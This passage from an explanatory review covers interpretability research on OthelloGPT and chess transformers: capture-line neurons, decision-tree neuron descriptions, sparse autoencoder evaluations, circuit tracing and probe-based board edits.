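Maar found a neuron that follows the rule for captures more closely. In his D4 example, the attention heads of layer 1 first restored the label "mine". The MLP in the same layer then wrote that the latest move had flipped D4, making the disc "yours". Attribution pointed to a single neuron, L1N1411. Its weights suggest that it responds to a move on H8, G7 or F6 that captures the discs on the diagonal up to C3, where the opponent already has a disc. He and colleagues found comparable learned features in their smaller network, such as one for a move on A4 that flips the disc next to it.

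Each neuron has one fixed set of input weights, and different squares are represented by different directions, so a neuron that detects captures along one line can't detect the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The network would need many such neurons to cover the whole board. Counting every starting square, direction on the board and number of captured discs gives 1,036 possible lines, or 960 without those that start on one of the four central squares. Each of OthelloGPT's MLP layers has 2,048 neurons, which is enough for a separate neuron for every line.

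To test this idea, Maar defined one rule for each combination of an end disc, a direction and a number of captured discs. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, he kept the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the kept neurons compute which discs flip, the network should still mark the right discs as flipped. It did no better than when he replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that the test left much of the layer intact.

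He takes this as mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out readable rules. He also says that his criterion for matching neurons to rules could have been stricter, and that his code may contain a bug because he checked it thoroughly on only one example. The result isn't direct evidence against L1N421, whose rule depends on which squares are occupied and takes no account of a disc at the far end. A set of rough heuristics like this could produce the board even if few neurons match Maar's exact capture rules.

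Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for rules less restrictively by training decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees worked best for neurons in layers 5 and 6, after the network has computed most of the board. Singh and colleagues conclude that layers 0 to 4 appear to build the board in a more distributed way, and they describe the copying of ownership between moves, which Maar reported, as a mechanism that isn't rule-based. But the trees received the true, finished board as input, while a neuron in layer 1 can only respond to a partial one. Trees trained on the network's own encoded board performed about as well, which partly answers this objection. The trees were also only four levels deep, so they could miss rules with more conditions.

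### One capture from start to finish

The opening used to explain the rules shows how these parts could fit together. Black plays C5, which flips D5 to black, and White replies with C6, which flips it back to white. It is now Black's turn, so D5 should be "yours". The table lists a possible chain of steps and the evidence that OthelloGPT does something similar.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 heads mark C5 and C6 as occupied | Weights, activations and changes to the input |
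| At C5, the layer 0 MLP marks D5 as flipped | Probes find many flips after layer 0, but the component for this flip is conjecture |
| At C6, a layer 1 head reads this from C5 and labels D5 as mine | Weights, plus Maar's test with most of the input removed |
| A layer 1 neuron detects C6, D5 and E4 in a line and labels D5 as yours | Weights and activations for similar neurons; the wider ablation test failed |
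| Later layers use the label to predict Black's moves | Interventions on the encoded board |

Direct attribution might split the final label as follows (the numbers are invented). The numbers give the value of D5 along the "mine minus yours" direction at the position of C6, so a positive total means "mine".

| Component | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of C6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Layer 0 attention | +0.1 | −0.1 |
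| Layer 0 MLP | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Layer 1 head that reads C5 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Other layer 1 heads | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Layer 1 neuron for the line C6–D5–E4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Rest of the layer 1 MLP | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Later layers | −0.6 | −1.5 |

The head that reads C5 directly contributes 0.9 against the correct final label, but it also supplies information that the neuron for the line needs. That neuron can detect a capture only if D5 was Black's beforehand, which it learns from this head. Removing the head's direct contribution would lower the total to −2.4, making D5 more clearly "yours". If the neuron then failed to fire, the total would rise by 1.2 to −1.2, and D5 would be less clearly "yours" than with the head in place. A component's direct contribution can therefore have the opposite sign from its effect on the result.

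## Circuit tracing: how the board becomes a prediction of legal moves

By the end of layer 5, OthelloGPT's residual stream contains a nearly complete representation of the board, which the network still has to turn into a score for each of the 60 playable squares. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs, which the final matrix can't detect, so the MLP layers have to do most of this computation.

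### A neuron that tests one line

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream x and passes it through a nonlinear function g:

a = g(w·x + b)

The neuron then adds a·v to the stream, where v is its output vector. The vector w holds the neuron's input weights, and b is a constant. If w is a combination of board directions, w·x is a weighted sum of facts about particular squares. The function g passes large positive values through and reduces most negative ones to nearly zero, so b can act as a threshold.

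Neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393), which led Nanda to the relative labels, appears to work this way. In Li's notation, it seems to respond when C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine. The squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C1 would outflank the one on D2. Nanda calls these squares C0, D1 and E2 because he counts columns from 0.

In a simplified version with invented weights, let e be 1 if a square is empty and 0 if it is occupied. Let m be +1 for my disc, −1 for yours and 0 for an empty square. The neuron computes

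a = max(0, e(C1) − m(D2) + m(E3) − 2)

| C1 | D2 | E3 | Sum before subtracting 2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yours | mine | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| empty | yours | empty | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| empty | yours | yours | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| empty | mine | mine | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| occupied | yours | mine | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |

Only the complete pattern exceeds the threshold. Suppose the output vector v has a dot product of 3 with the final matrix's weights for C1. Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron then adds 3 to C1's logit, which multiplies the move's probability relative to any other move by about 20. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves were roughly 8,000 times as likely as illegal ones, so one contribution of this size would not be enough to produce that ratio.

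He et al. use a similar breakdown to trace predictions backwards through MLP layers. The usual activation functions multiply their input by a gate that depends on that input. He et al. hold the gate at its actual value, so the neuron's output becomes a sum with a share for each input feature. In the example, each of the three squares has a share of 1 and the constant has −2, so the activation is 1. Removing one square's feature lowers the activation by its share, to 0. Removing two also gives an activation of 0, but the remaining shares add up to −1 because the approximation keeps the gate open when it would actually close.

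### How well the description fits

Nanda found the neuron L5N1393 by comparing two versions of a 30-move game that differed only in the last move. C1 was legal in one version and illegal in the other. Copying this neuron's activation from the legal version into the illegal one restored 75% of the difference in C1's logit. Part of the effect was indirect, because the copied activation also weakened neurons in layer 7 that lower C1's logit.

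When Nanda instead copied activations from the second run into the first, one neuron at a time, no neuron proved necessary. He suspects that the network has backups. Li trained the network with dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero and so favours solutions that don't depend on any one component.

Nanda also looked at the 1% of positions, taken from 50 games, where L5N1393 was most active. In all of them, D2 was "yours" and E3 was "mine". The board directions account for 64% of the neuron's input weights. If this is a share of squared length, the figure for a random vector would be about 24%, because the board directions span roughly 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions.

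The three-square description is still incomplete. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but the neuron's activation was negative in many other positions with the pattern. The neuron also slightly raises the score of D2, which can't be legal when the pattern is present.

Similar neurons appear in at least one other network. *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a model with 6 million parameters that predicts legal moves on a 6 × 6 board 99.97% of the time. The next post in the series, *othello gpt 1* (2025), reports a neuron that is active when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's piece and F4 holds the player's. When active, the neuron raises the score for F2.

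### A bag of heuristics

On the full board, each playable square has between 15 and 18 lines that could make it a legal move. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons that detect these lines. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded a threshold. For each neuron, they then looked for a group of lines such that the neuron fires exactly when at least one of them is on the board.

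Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons each matched a group of lines with an F1 score above 0.99. Lin and colleagues accepted only groups whose lines all make the same move legal, because some neurons are active on every move and would trivially match the group of all lines. The matching neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the 1,036 possible lines. Including all neurons and lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raises coverage to 90.6%. A line counts as covered if it belongs to a matched group, even if no neuron matches that line alone.

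To test whether these neurons affect the predictions, Lin and colleagues ablated them in games that contained one of their lines. In layers 3 to 6, this took an average of 1.5 percentage points off the probability of the move that the line makes legal, and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03 points. The effect is specific to the right square but small, since a legal move in a position with ten legal moves should have a probability of 10%.

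In layer 7, ablation instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to equalise the probabilities of legal moves, as training on random games requires. Without some correction, a move made legal by three lines could score higher than a move made legal by only one.

Other parts of the network seem to follow cruder rules. When Lin and colleagues applied the final matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, illegal moves next to an occupied square tended to score higher than other illegal moves. Every legal move is next to an occupied square, so adjacency is a useful first filter. They also found "clock neurons" that respond mainly to the move number. These could raise the scores of corners and edges late in the game, when moves there are more often legal.

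These rules often conflict. The layer 1 neuron L1N421, for example, sometimes assigns a disc to the wrong player, and later layers correct it. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that OthelloGPT adds up many independent rules of this kind, each tied to a small part of the board. They can't rule out that it has also learned a single short algorithm.

### Decision trees as descriptions of neurons

Singh and colleagues automate the search for such rules with decision trees, which don't require a rule to match one of the known lines. Each tree predicts one neuron's activation from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, so it sorts positions into at most 16 groups. They trained the trees on 6,000 games, with questions drawn from a set of 320.

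For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a decision tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. The trees did better than sparse linear regression and RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns rules for yes-or-no classification. Unlike a linear model, which weights each square separately, a tree can represent conditions that matter only in combination, such as the states of the squares in a line.

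Each branch of a tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule, such as "C1 is empty and D2 is yours and E3 is mine". A neuron whose tree has several such branches fires when any of the rules holds. Singh and colleagues released a tool that takes a pattern and returns the neurons whose trees respond to it.

They first tested the trees by replacing the activations of the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, in up to seven layers at once (excluding layer 7). The network's accuracy at predicting legal moves stayed high. When they instead set the same neurons to their average activation or removed them, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

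This is evidence that the trees summarize what the neurons compute, but the test was limited. Neurons whose trees fit poorly kept their own activations. The trees also took the true board as input, so the substitution supplied information that the network would otherwise have had to compute.

### Removing the neurons for one line

In a second, more specific test, Singh and colleagues picked two three-square lines for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column, that each make a move there legal. They randomly made one line the target and the other the control, then removed the neurons whose trees respond to the target line. If the trees are right, this should lower the move's probability much more when the target line makes the move legal than when the control line does.

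The table gives the results over 500 games. The outer squares are the 48 outside the central 4 × 4.

| Effect on the move | Target, all squares | Control, all squares | Target, outer squares | Control, outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability below 10% of its former value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% of its former value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
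| Probability below 1% of its former value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The removal affects the target line more than the control on every measure. The difference is largest, about tenfold, for near-total losses on the outer squares. Squares near the centre give weaker results, which Singh and colleagues attribute to neurons that these squares share.

Even so, the move keeps more than a tenth of its former probability in 71% of the target cases, and more than a hundredth in 94%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network must have other ways of predicting these moves. Some of the remaining probability may simply be there because another line also made the move legal, since they excluded positions with the control line but apparently not positions with other legalizing lines.

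Accuracy barely reflects the damage, because a legal move's logit can fall a long way and still be higher than those of the illegal moves. After the removal, the network's highest-ranked moves were still all legal in 99.4% of target cases. In one example, the logit of a legal move fell from 8.56 to 4.05, but the move stayed among the top-ranked because the illegal moves were at about 2.19.

The trees also leave much of the network undescribed. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fall below the 0.7 threshold, and those above it can still have nearly 30% of their variance unexplained. Four questions are too few to check a line with three opposing discs, which involves five squares. Some computations may be spread over groups of neurons, and a method that fits one neuron at a time would miss them.

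### Moves that appear before the board

If OthelloGPT computes the board first and then uses it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the earliest layer at which the linear probe was right on all 64 squares and the earliest layer at which the N highest-ranked moves were the N legal ones. They ranked the moves at each layer by applying the final matrix to that layer's output.

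Early in the game, the correct board usually appeared in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, this order was sometimes reversed, and the reversal became more common towards the end. In a growing share of late positions, the probe did not decode a fully correct board at any layer.

Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is demanding, because a probe that is right on 99% of squares would get the whole board right only about half the time if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares and the other only the squares that make each legal move possible. Late in the game, the moves still often came before the board.

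They offer two explanations. One is that the network contains several circuits and can use simpler ones late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It might, for example, combine the fact that a square is empty with whether it lies on the edge or has the player's own discs around it. If three of the last four empty squares are legal moves, a network that had information only about which squares were empty, and ranked those four at random, would put the three legal ones on top a quarter of the time. OthelloGPT has nearly complete information about which squares are empty before layer 0's MLP acts.

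The other explanation is gradual refinement, in which early layers make a rough prediction and later layers improve it as the board becomes available. Applying the final matrix after each layer shows steady improvement. The top-ranked move is illegal 21.5% of the time after layer 0, compared with 85.6% for a randomly initialised network. The trained network's rate falls to 4.9% after layer 4, 1.5% after layer 5 and 0.1% after layer 7.

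Layers 1 to 4 each remove between a quarter and two fifths of the errors left by the previous layer, while layers 5, 6 and 7 each remove more than two thirds. Singh and colleagues also found the most neurons with clear rules in layers 5 and 6. The network has some information about legal moves from the start, but it makes its largest relative gains once its representation of the board is nearly complete.

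Other results also suggest that the two stages overlap. Lin and colleagues found no sharp boundary between them. One of Nanda's edits worked after layer 3 but failed after layer 4, as one would expect if some later computation had already begun by then. *From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes on the stream after layer 5 can already separate legal moves from illegal ones. They can also distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that capture nothing and moves that would be legal only for the opponent.

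Nanda and colleagues' edits to the encoded board still worked after move 30, so the network uses the board even late in the game. This result is consistent with both explanations. Simpler circuits could operate alongside the ones that read the board, or predictions based on the board could replace early guesses.

Nanda and colleagues also leave open why the probe becomes less accurate in late positions. The network might not compute a full board because it doesn't need one, or it might use other circuits because it fails to compute the board correctly. *From States to Dynamics* found that the total probability on illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This fits the second possibility somewhat better, since any simpler circuits evidently don't make up for all the lost accuracy.

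### Whether local rules amount to a world model

OthelloGPT seems not to have learned the rule for legal moves in a general form, which is an argument against calling this a world model. It has separate neurons for separate lines, whereas a programmer would write one check and apply it to every square and direction. Nothing in its design makes a rule in one corner agree with the matching rule in another. Lin and colleagues point out that the network has millions of parameters and thousands of rules, yet makes errors that a simple program would not. They suggest that these errors may come from rare positions that the rules handle badly.

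A reader who replied to their post questions the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. A program that checks for legal moves also performs a long series of local tests. If a machine performed all the tests at once, an observer would find many small, unrelated operations and no sign of the loop that generated them. The reader borrows a criterion from circuit theory, where a family of circuits counts as one algorithm if a short program can generate every member. By analogy, a collection of rules that can be generated from a short description could be a single algorithm that runs in parallel.

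The line patterns meet this test fairly well, because a starting square, a direction and a number of opposing discs are enough to generate all 1,036. The clock neurons and the preference for squares next to occupied ones do not follow from that description. A short description of the lines also does not show that training found a general rule, since the network could have learned each line separately from the games where it occurred.

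Another reply argues that a transformer has little alternative. OthelloGPT has to check every square in a single pass, so even a rule that applied everywhere would need many copies, and storing one full condition per line may take no more capacity. The reply also argues that the model can read only unfinished earlier boards, which favours estimates that are probably right over an exact calculation of flips.

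OthelloGPT can be said to have a world model because the term, in its narrow sense, concerns the state of the game, not the form of the rules applied to it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats OthelloGPT as a system with an internal model, and emphasises that legality depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the latest move. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a crow that calls out legal Othello moves. After someone rearranges the discs, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position, so it must be keeping track of the board. The interventions on OthelloGPT provide the same kind of evidence.

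These interventions also suggest that the rules share one board. After a change to one set of directions, the predicted moves as a group match the edited board almost perfectly. If each rule relied on its own record of the discs, the change would alter some predictions and leave others as they were. Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy directly by removing the probe's directions after layer 5 and training a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, which they take as chance for three labels and as evidence that the board has only one linear encoding. But always guessing the most common state gives 46% in Garg's data, so the 33% may be accuracy averaged over the three states. The test could also have missed a nonlinear copy.

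Because local rules use a shared board, they can give correct predictions in positions that no game reaches. A rule for one diagonal needs only the labels on that diagonal, regardless of the moves that produced them or the rest of the board. It also means that one faulty rule can produce an illegal move from a correct board, so decoding the board accurately does not guarantee consistently legal play.

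The network's size may also have affected how it learned to predict legal moves. The board takes up about a quarter of the residual stream, and Lin and colleagues suspect that OthelloGPT is large enough to store many special cases that would not fit in a smaller network. They propose training networks of different sizes to test whether smaller ones learn more general rules.

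## Sparse autoencoders: finding the board without labels

A probe can find only the properties researchers have thought to label. Li and colleagues labelled discs black and white, so their linear probes missed the model's linear representation of the board. Othello has few plausible labels to try, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model might represent. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from activations, without labels, and researchers then work out what each direction means. Othello is a good test of this method because probes have already found directions to compare the results with.

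### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that each activation x is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ of length one and an activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive. The constant vector b is the same for every input. There are usually more features than numbers in x. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used 4,096 or 8,192 features for OthelloGPT's 512 numbers. Their standard autoencoder computes the feature activations and then the reconstruction x̂:

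f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b

The columns of W_d are the directions. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The autoencoder's training loss has two terms, and neither refers to the board. The first is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Making every activation slightly smaller reduces this penalty, so the reconstructions come out too small. Karvonen and colleagues measured them at around 80% of the right size for Othello. Their fix, p-annealing, replaces each fᵢ in the penalty with fᵢᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, every active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty however strong it is, so shrinking it barely lowers the penalty.

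The penalty can also favour features for combinations of squares. Suppose three discs often occur together, and each adds a vector of length one at right angles to the other two. Three separate features, each with an activation of 1, reconstruct the sum with a penalty of 3λ. A single feature pointing along the sum needs an activation of √3, so the penalty is about 1.73λ. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore lower its loss by learning common combinations, even if the network stores each square separately.

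### Nine features out of 180

In an early test published in 2024, Robert Huben and co-workers trained their own copy of OthelloGPT on 640,000 games, compared with Li's 20 million. About 5% of the moves it predicted were illegal. Linear probes on the residual stream after layer 6 misread 10% of squares. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the same layer.

A single feature counted as a match for a square's state if it separated positions with that state from all other positions with an AUROC above 0.9. The AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with that state than in a random position without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe directions passed this test for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, failing only on the four central squares. The autoencoder had matching features for 9 of the 180.

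All nine detected whether a square was empty, the easiest property to compute. The best feature for a disc's owner scored 0.86 on a corner square, where discs never flip. Some features that failed the test still had a clear meaning. One was most active when five squares in a line all held white discs, and weakly active when the five squares beside them did.

The first autoencoder used the same weights for encoding and decoding. Using separate weights and earlier layers raised the count to 33 of 180. The weak network can't fully explain the low count, because another group reported very similar results with Li's original network.

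### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations after layer 5 of OthelloGPT, and as many on activations after the same layer of a chess model with the same design. They scored each autoencoder in two ways, both of which excluded empty squares.

The first score, coverage, asks whether the dictionary contains a feature for each property, such as "C5 is mine". It treats each feature as on or off, depending on whether its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each property g in a set G, it takes the feature that predicts g best and averages the resulting F1 scores:

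coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(feature i, g)

The second score, board reconstruction, uses all the features together. For each feature, Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find the board properties that hold at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted every property linked in this way to any active feature and computed the F1 score of the resulting board. The table gives the best results.

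| Score | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders recover most of the Othello board, but less than the probes do. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that autoencoders miss some of the information in the network's activations.

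The coverage of 0.52 may understate how well the features match the board. *From States to Dynamics*, which reuses these tests, explains that the scoring code divides by 192 properties although only 128 remain without the empty squares, so Othello coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the same code produced the table, 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 score of 0.78. The random network's score is consistent with this. Each player holds about 26% of the squares on average, so a feature that was always on would have an F1 score of about 0.42, and two thirds of that is 0.28. The probe's 0.99 is above the 0.667 limit, so it would have to come from a different calculation.

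Random networks are an important check for chess as well. The best feature for whether the player to move still has a queen scored 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on a random one, so the high score is little evidence of what training added. For forks, where one piece attacks two others, the scores were 0.38 and 0.07. Even the linear probe reached only 0.68 for forks, which suggests that the chess model doesn't represent them linearly.

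### Why 5% and 95% can both be right

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between coverage and reconstruction to features that represent several squares together, such as a chess feature for a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. When active, such a feature reliably indicates each piece, but it stays off in most positions that contain only one of them.

An invented Othello example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose three features each activate in a different third of the positions where D5 is mine, and in no other positions.

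| Test | Result for "D5 is mine" |
|---|---|
| Best AUROC of a single feature | 0.67, so no match |
| Coverage | 0.50 |
| Board reconstruction | 1.00 |

Huben's AUROC threshold of 0.9 is strict for features like these, because a feature with no false alarms must be on in at least 80% of the positions that have the property to reach it.

Karvonen's autoencoders also had four or eight times as many features as Huben's and trained on 300 million activations, compared with about 21 million, including repeats. Another researcher who reused Huben's code reported significantly better results from several alternatives to the standard penalty. In Karvonen's tests, dictionaries with 8,192 features beat those with 4,096 on both board scores, but the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures that need no labels, which are the number of active features and how well the network predicts when the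 reconstruction replaces the real activation.

Newer designs have not clearly improved on these results. *From States to Dynamics*, which mainly aims to detect illegal moves, compares eight types of autoencoder on OthelloGPT, including five of Karvonen's, with roughly 180 to 260 features active at a time. Their reconstruction scores range from 0.464 to 0.938. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a design that learns nested dictionaries of increasing size and finds no significant difference from four older types on the board-game scores. It suggests that this may be partly because the chess model has a width of 512, so 150 active features already amount to a large share of its capacity. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) also uses the chess coverage score.

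*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders. It reports that they find more robust and better separated features in OthelloGPT than linear probes do, and that probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. This is compatible with the probes' higher scores, because an autoencoder could reveal how squares combine while predicting each square's state less accurately.

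### Features that the autoencoder misses

An autoencoder's low recovery rate is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation. Huben's probes could read the squares that the autoencoder missed, and Nanda and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's predictions by editing along directions found by similar probes. The autoencoder's loss depends only on reconstruction and sparsity, not on which directions later layers use.

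The missing features could still reflect how the network works. Many neurons in layers 5 and 6 detect whole lines of discs, so the stream there contains combinations of squares as well as individual squares. A learned feature for a combination may correspond to one of these neurons' outputs, or it may just let the autoencoder reconstruct several squares with fewer active features. Huben found the most single-square features in layers 2 to 4, before most of the line detectors, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. Singh and colleagues propose using their decision-tree descriptions of neurons to check whether other methods recover the same structure.

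An autoencoder can produce features with clear meanings and still lack a separate feature for a variable that the network uses. Only the probes showed that 171 features were missing from Huben's dictionary, so similar gaps could go unnoticed in networks whose hidden state is unknown.

However, the autoencoders did well where researchers had made the mistake with black and white. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features usually depend on whose turn it is. One chess feature responded to a knight on e2 when Black was to move and to a knight on e7 when White was to move, apparently because both are the opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank. Such a feature could have alerted a researcher to the relative encoding, although Karvonen and colleagues already knew of Nanda's result.

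### Tracing a circuit between learned features

He and colleagues used learned features to trace how their smaller Othello network, of width 128, computes the board. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention and MLP layer. Since these outputs add up in the residual stream, the input to any later layer is approximately a sum of learned features from earlier layers.

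An attention head's effect on a later feature therefore splits into one term for each earlier feature at each position:

contribution = Aᵢⱼ × cₖ × (e · W_O W_V dₖ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, cₖ is the earlier feature's activation at position j, and dₖ is its direction. W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and e is the vector of the later feature's encoder weights. The last factor depends only on weights, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation.

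He and colleagues picked a game at random in which White's move 8, on B5, had just flipped the black disc on C4. (They count columns from 0, so their column numbers are one lower than those used here.) They traced L2A474, the most active feature in the output of layer 2's attention. It represents six squares near the centre, and its three largest contributors account for all six.

| Position it comes from | Layer 1 MLP feature | What it represents | Layer 2 head that reads it |
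|---|---|---|---|
| White's move 6 | L1M179 | D3 is white | head 5 |
| Black's move 7 | L1M755 | C3, D4 and E5 are black | head 2 |
| White's move 8 | L1M379 | C4 and D5 are white | head 5 |

The features label discs by whether they belong to the player who has just moved. Head 5 reads from White's own moves and can copy those labels unchanged. Head 2 reads from Black's move, so it has to convert "own" to "opponent's". Maar later proposed the same kind of conversion for OthelloGPT. In each case, the listed head supplies between 105% and 113% of the total contribution, and the other heads together subtract the excess.

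Tracing back one more step, to the inputs of L1M379, explains how the network computed that C4 had flipped. The three largest contributors to L1M379 are layer 0 attention features for the last three moves, which were White's D3, Black's C4 and White's B5. These squares lie on one diagonal, and the MLP combines the white, black and white discs to mark the middle one as flipped. Because all three discs were recent, the example doesn't show how the network handles captures that involve older discs.

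He and colleagues also split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one from each of the two positions. For a layer 1 head that attends to the opponent's moves, the largest contributions came from the vectors that encode each move's place in the sequence and from early features for the colour of the move. The head can therefore distinguish the two players' moves without a representation of the board.

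He et al. approximated MLP layers by holding each neuron's gate fixed. They tested this on 180 MLP features by comparing the five most important inputs it identified with the five found by direct patching, which changes one input at a time and reruns the layer. Shared inputs made up 68% of the combined list on average, which corresponds to the two methods agreeing on about four of the five inputs. The approximation fails when either of two inputs is enough to switch a neuron off. No contribution passes through a neuron that is off, so the method credits a constant instead.

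The circuits are also less complete than the table suggests. The three contributors shown for L2A474 supply only a small part of its activation, although most of the other contributors have the same or a similar meaning. About 75% of the features in each dictionary were never active in 50,000 inputs. Some of the later MLP dictionaries were hardly sparse, using close to 128 features at a time to reconstruct a vector of 128 numbers. He and colleagues report that their dictionaries contain every type of feature known from probing, but they don't count how many squares have one, so their result can't settle the disagreement over recovery rates.

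Transcoders are another way to analyze MLP layers. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features, rather than reconstructing an activation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies transcoders to a much stronger chess network and checks the features with statistical tests based on the rules of chess and with ratings from three human players.

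## The same methods in chess, mazes and hidden-state processes

Othello is an unusually convenient test case. The moves determine the board exactly, each square has only three possible states, and a network trained on random games only has to predict which moves are legal. Other tasks lack some of these conveniences. Chess networks learn from games between people trying to win, maze solvers receive the whole layout in their input, and in a hidden Markov process even a perfect predictor can only estimate the state.

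### Chess boards

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Both have the same width and number of heads per layer as OthelloGPT. They read the written record of a game one character at a time and predict the next character. The record usually gives only the piece and its destination, such as "Nf3" for a knight moving to f3. Tracking the position therefore requires working out which knight could have made the move.

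The 8-layer network makes legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network does so 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 games the model played, every game differed from all games in the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen notes that the methods of Nanda and colleagues worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human championship games, and he suspects that it had too little training data. His chess dataset has 120 times as many games, so his results support this explanation, although chess also differs from Othello in other ways.

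Each chess square has 13 possible states, because it is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Karvonen trained linear probes for these states, and a further probe to tell players with a rating below 1550 from players above 2050. (Ratings use the Elo scale, on which stronger players have higher numbers.)

| Network | Squares read correctly | Players classified correctly |
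|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

These scores don't show whether the chess networks use relative encoding. Karvonen labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", but he trained separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. For each probe, "mine" always means the same colour, so labels for black and white would have worked equally well. Better evidence comes from the autoencoder features that Karvonen and co-workers later found in a chess model. These features usually depend on whose turn it is.

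The board is most readable at layer 6 in the smaller network and at layer 12 in the larger one. The larger network takes twice as many layers to reach a slightly more accurate board, though one might expect it to finish the board just as early and use its extra layers to choose a move.

### Removing a chess piece

To test whether the networks use the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move in each of 5,000 positions and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

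| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The fall in the first column of Karvonen's results is evidence that the networks do more than avoid the missing piece, although avoiding it could be enough to score well, as with the similar edit by Davis and colleagues. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves are legal without the piece and 85.4% are legal with it, so at least 6.6% are legal only without it. These are moves onto or through the square that the edit emptied. The minimum for the smaller network is 8.6%.

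Karvonen's edit to delete a pawn on c2 also made the probe's readout of the other pawns less distinct. He reached about 98% legal moves by trying a range of edit strengths in every position and keeping one that worked, and he treats that figure as an upper bound.

Editing a single layer of the smaller network worked best in the middle, as in OthelloGPT.

| Layer edited | Moves legal without the piece |
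|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 7.7% |
| Layer 1 | 23.0% |
| Layer 2 | 47.6% |
| Layer 3 | 73.4% |
| Layer 4 | 85.5% |
| Layer 5 | 77.2% |
| Layer 6 | 56.8% |
| Layer 7 | 42.5% |

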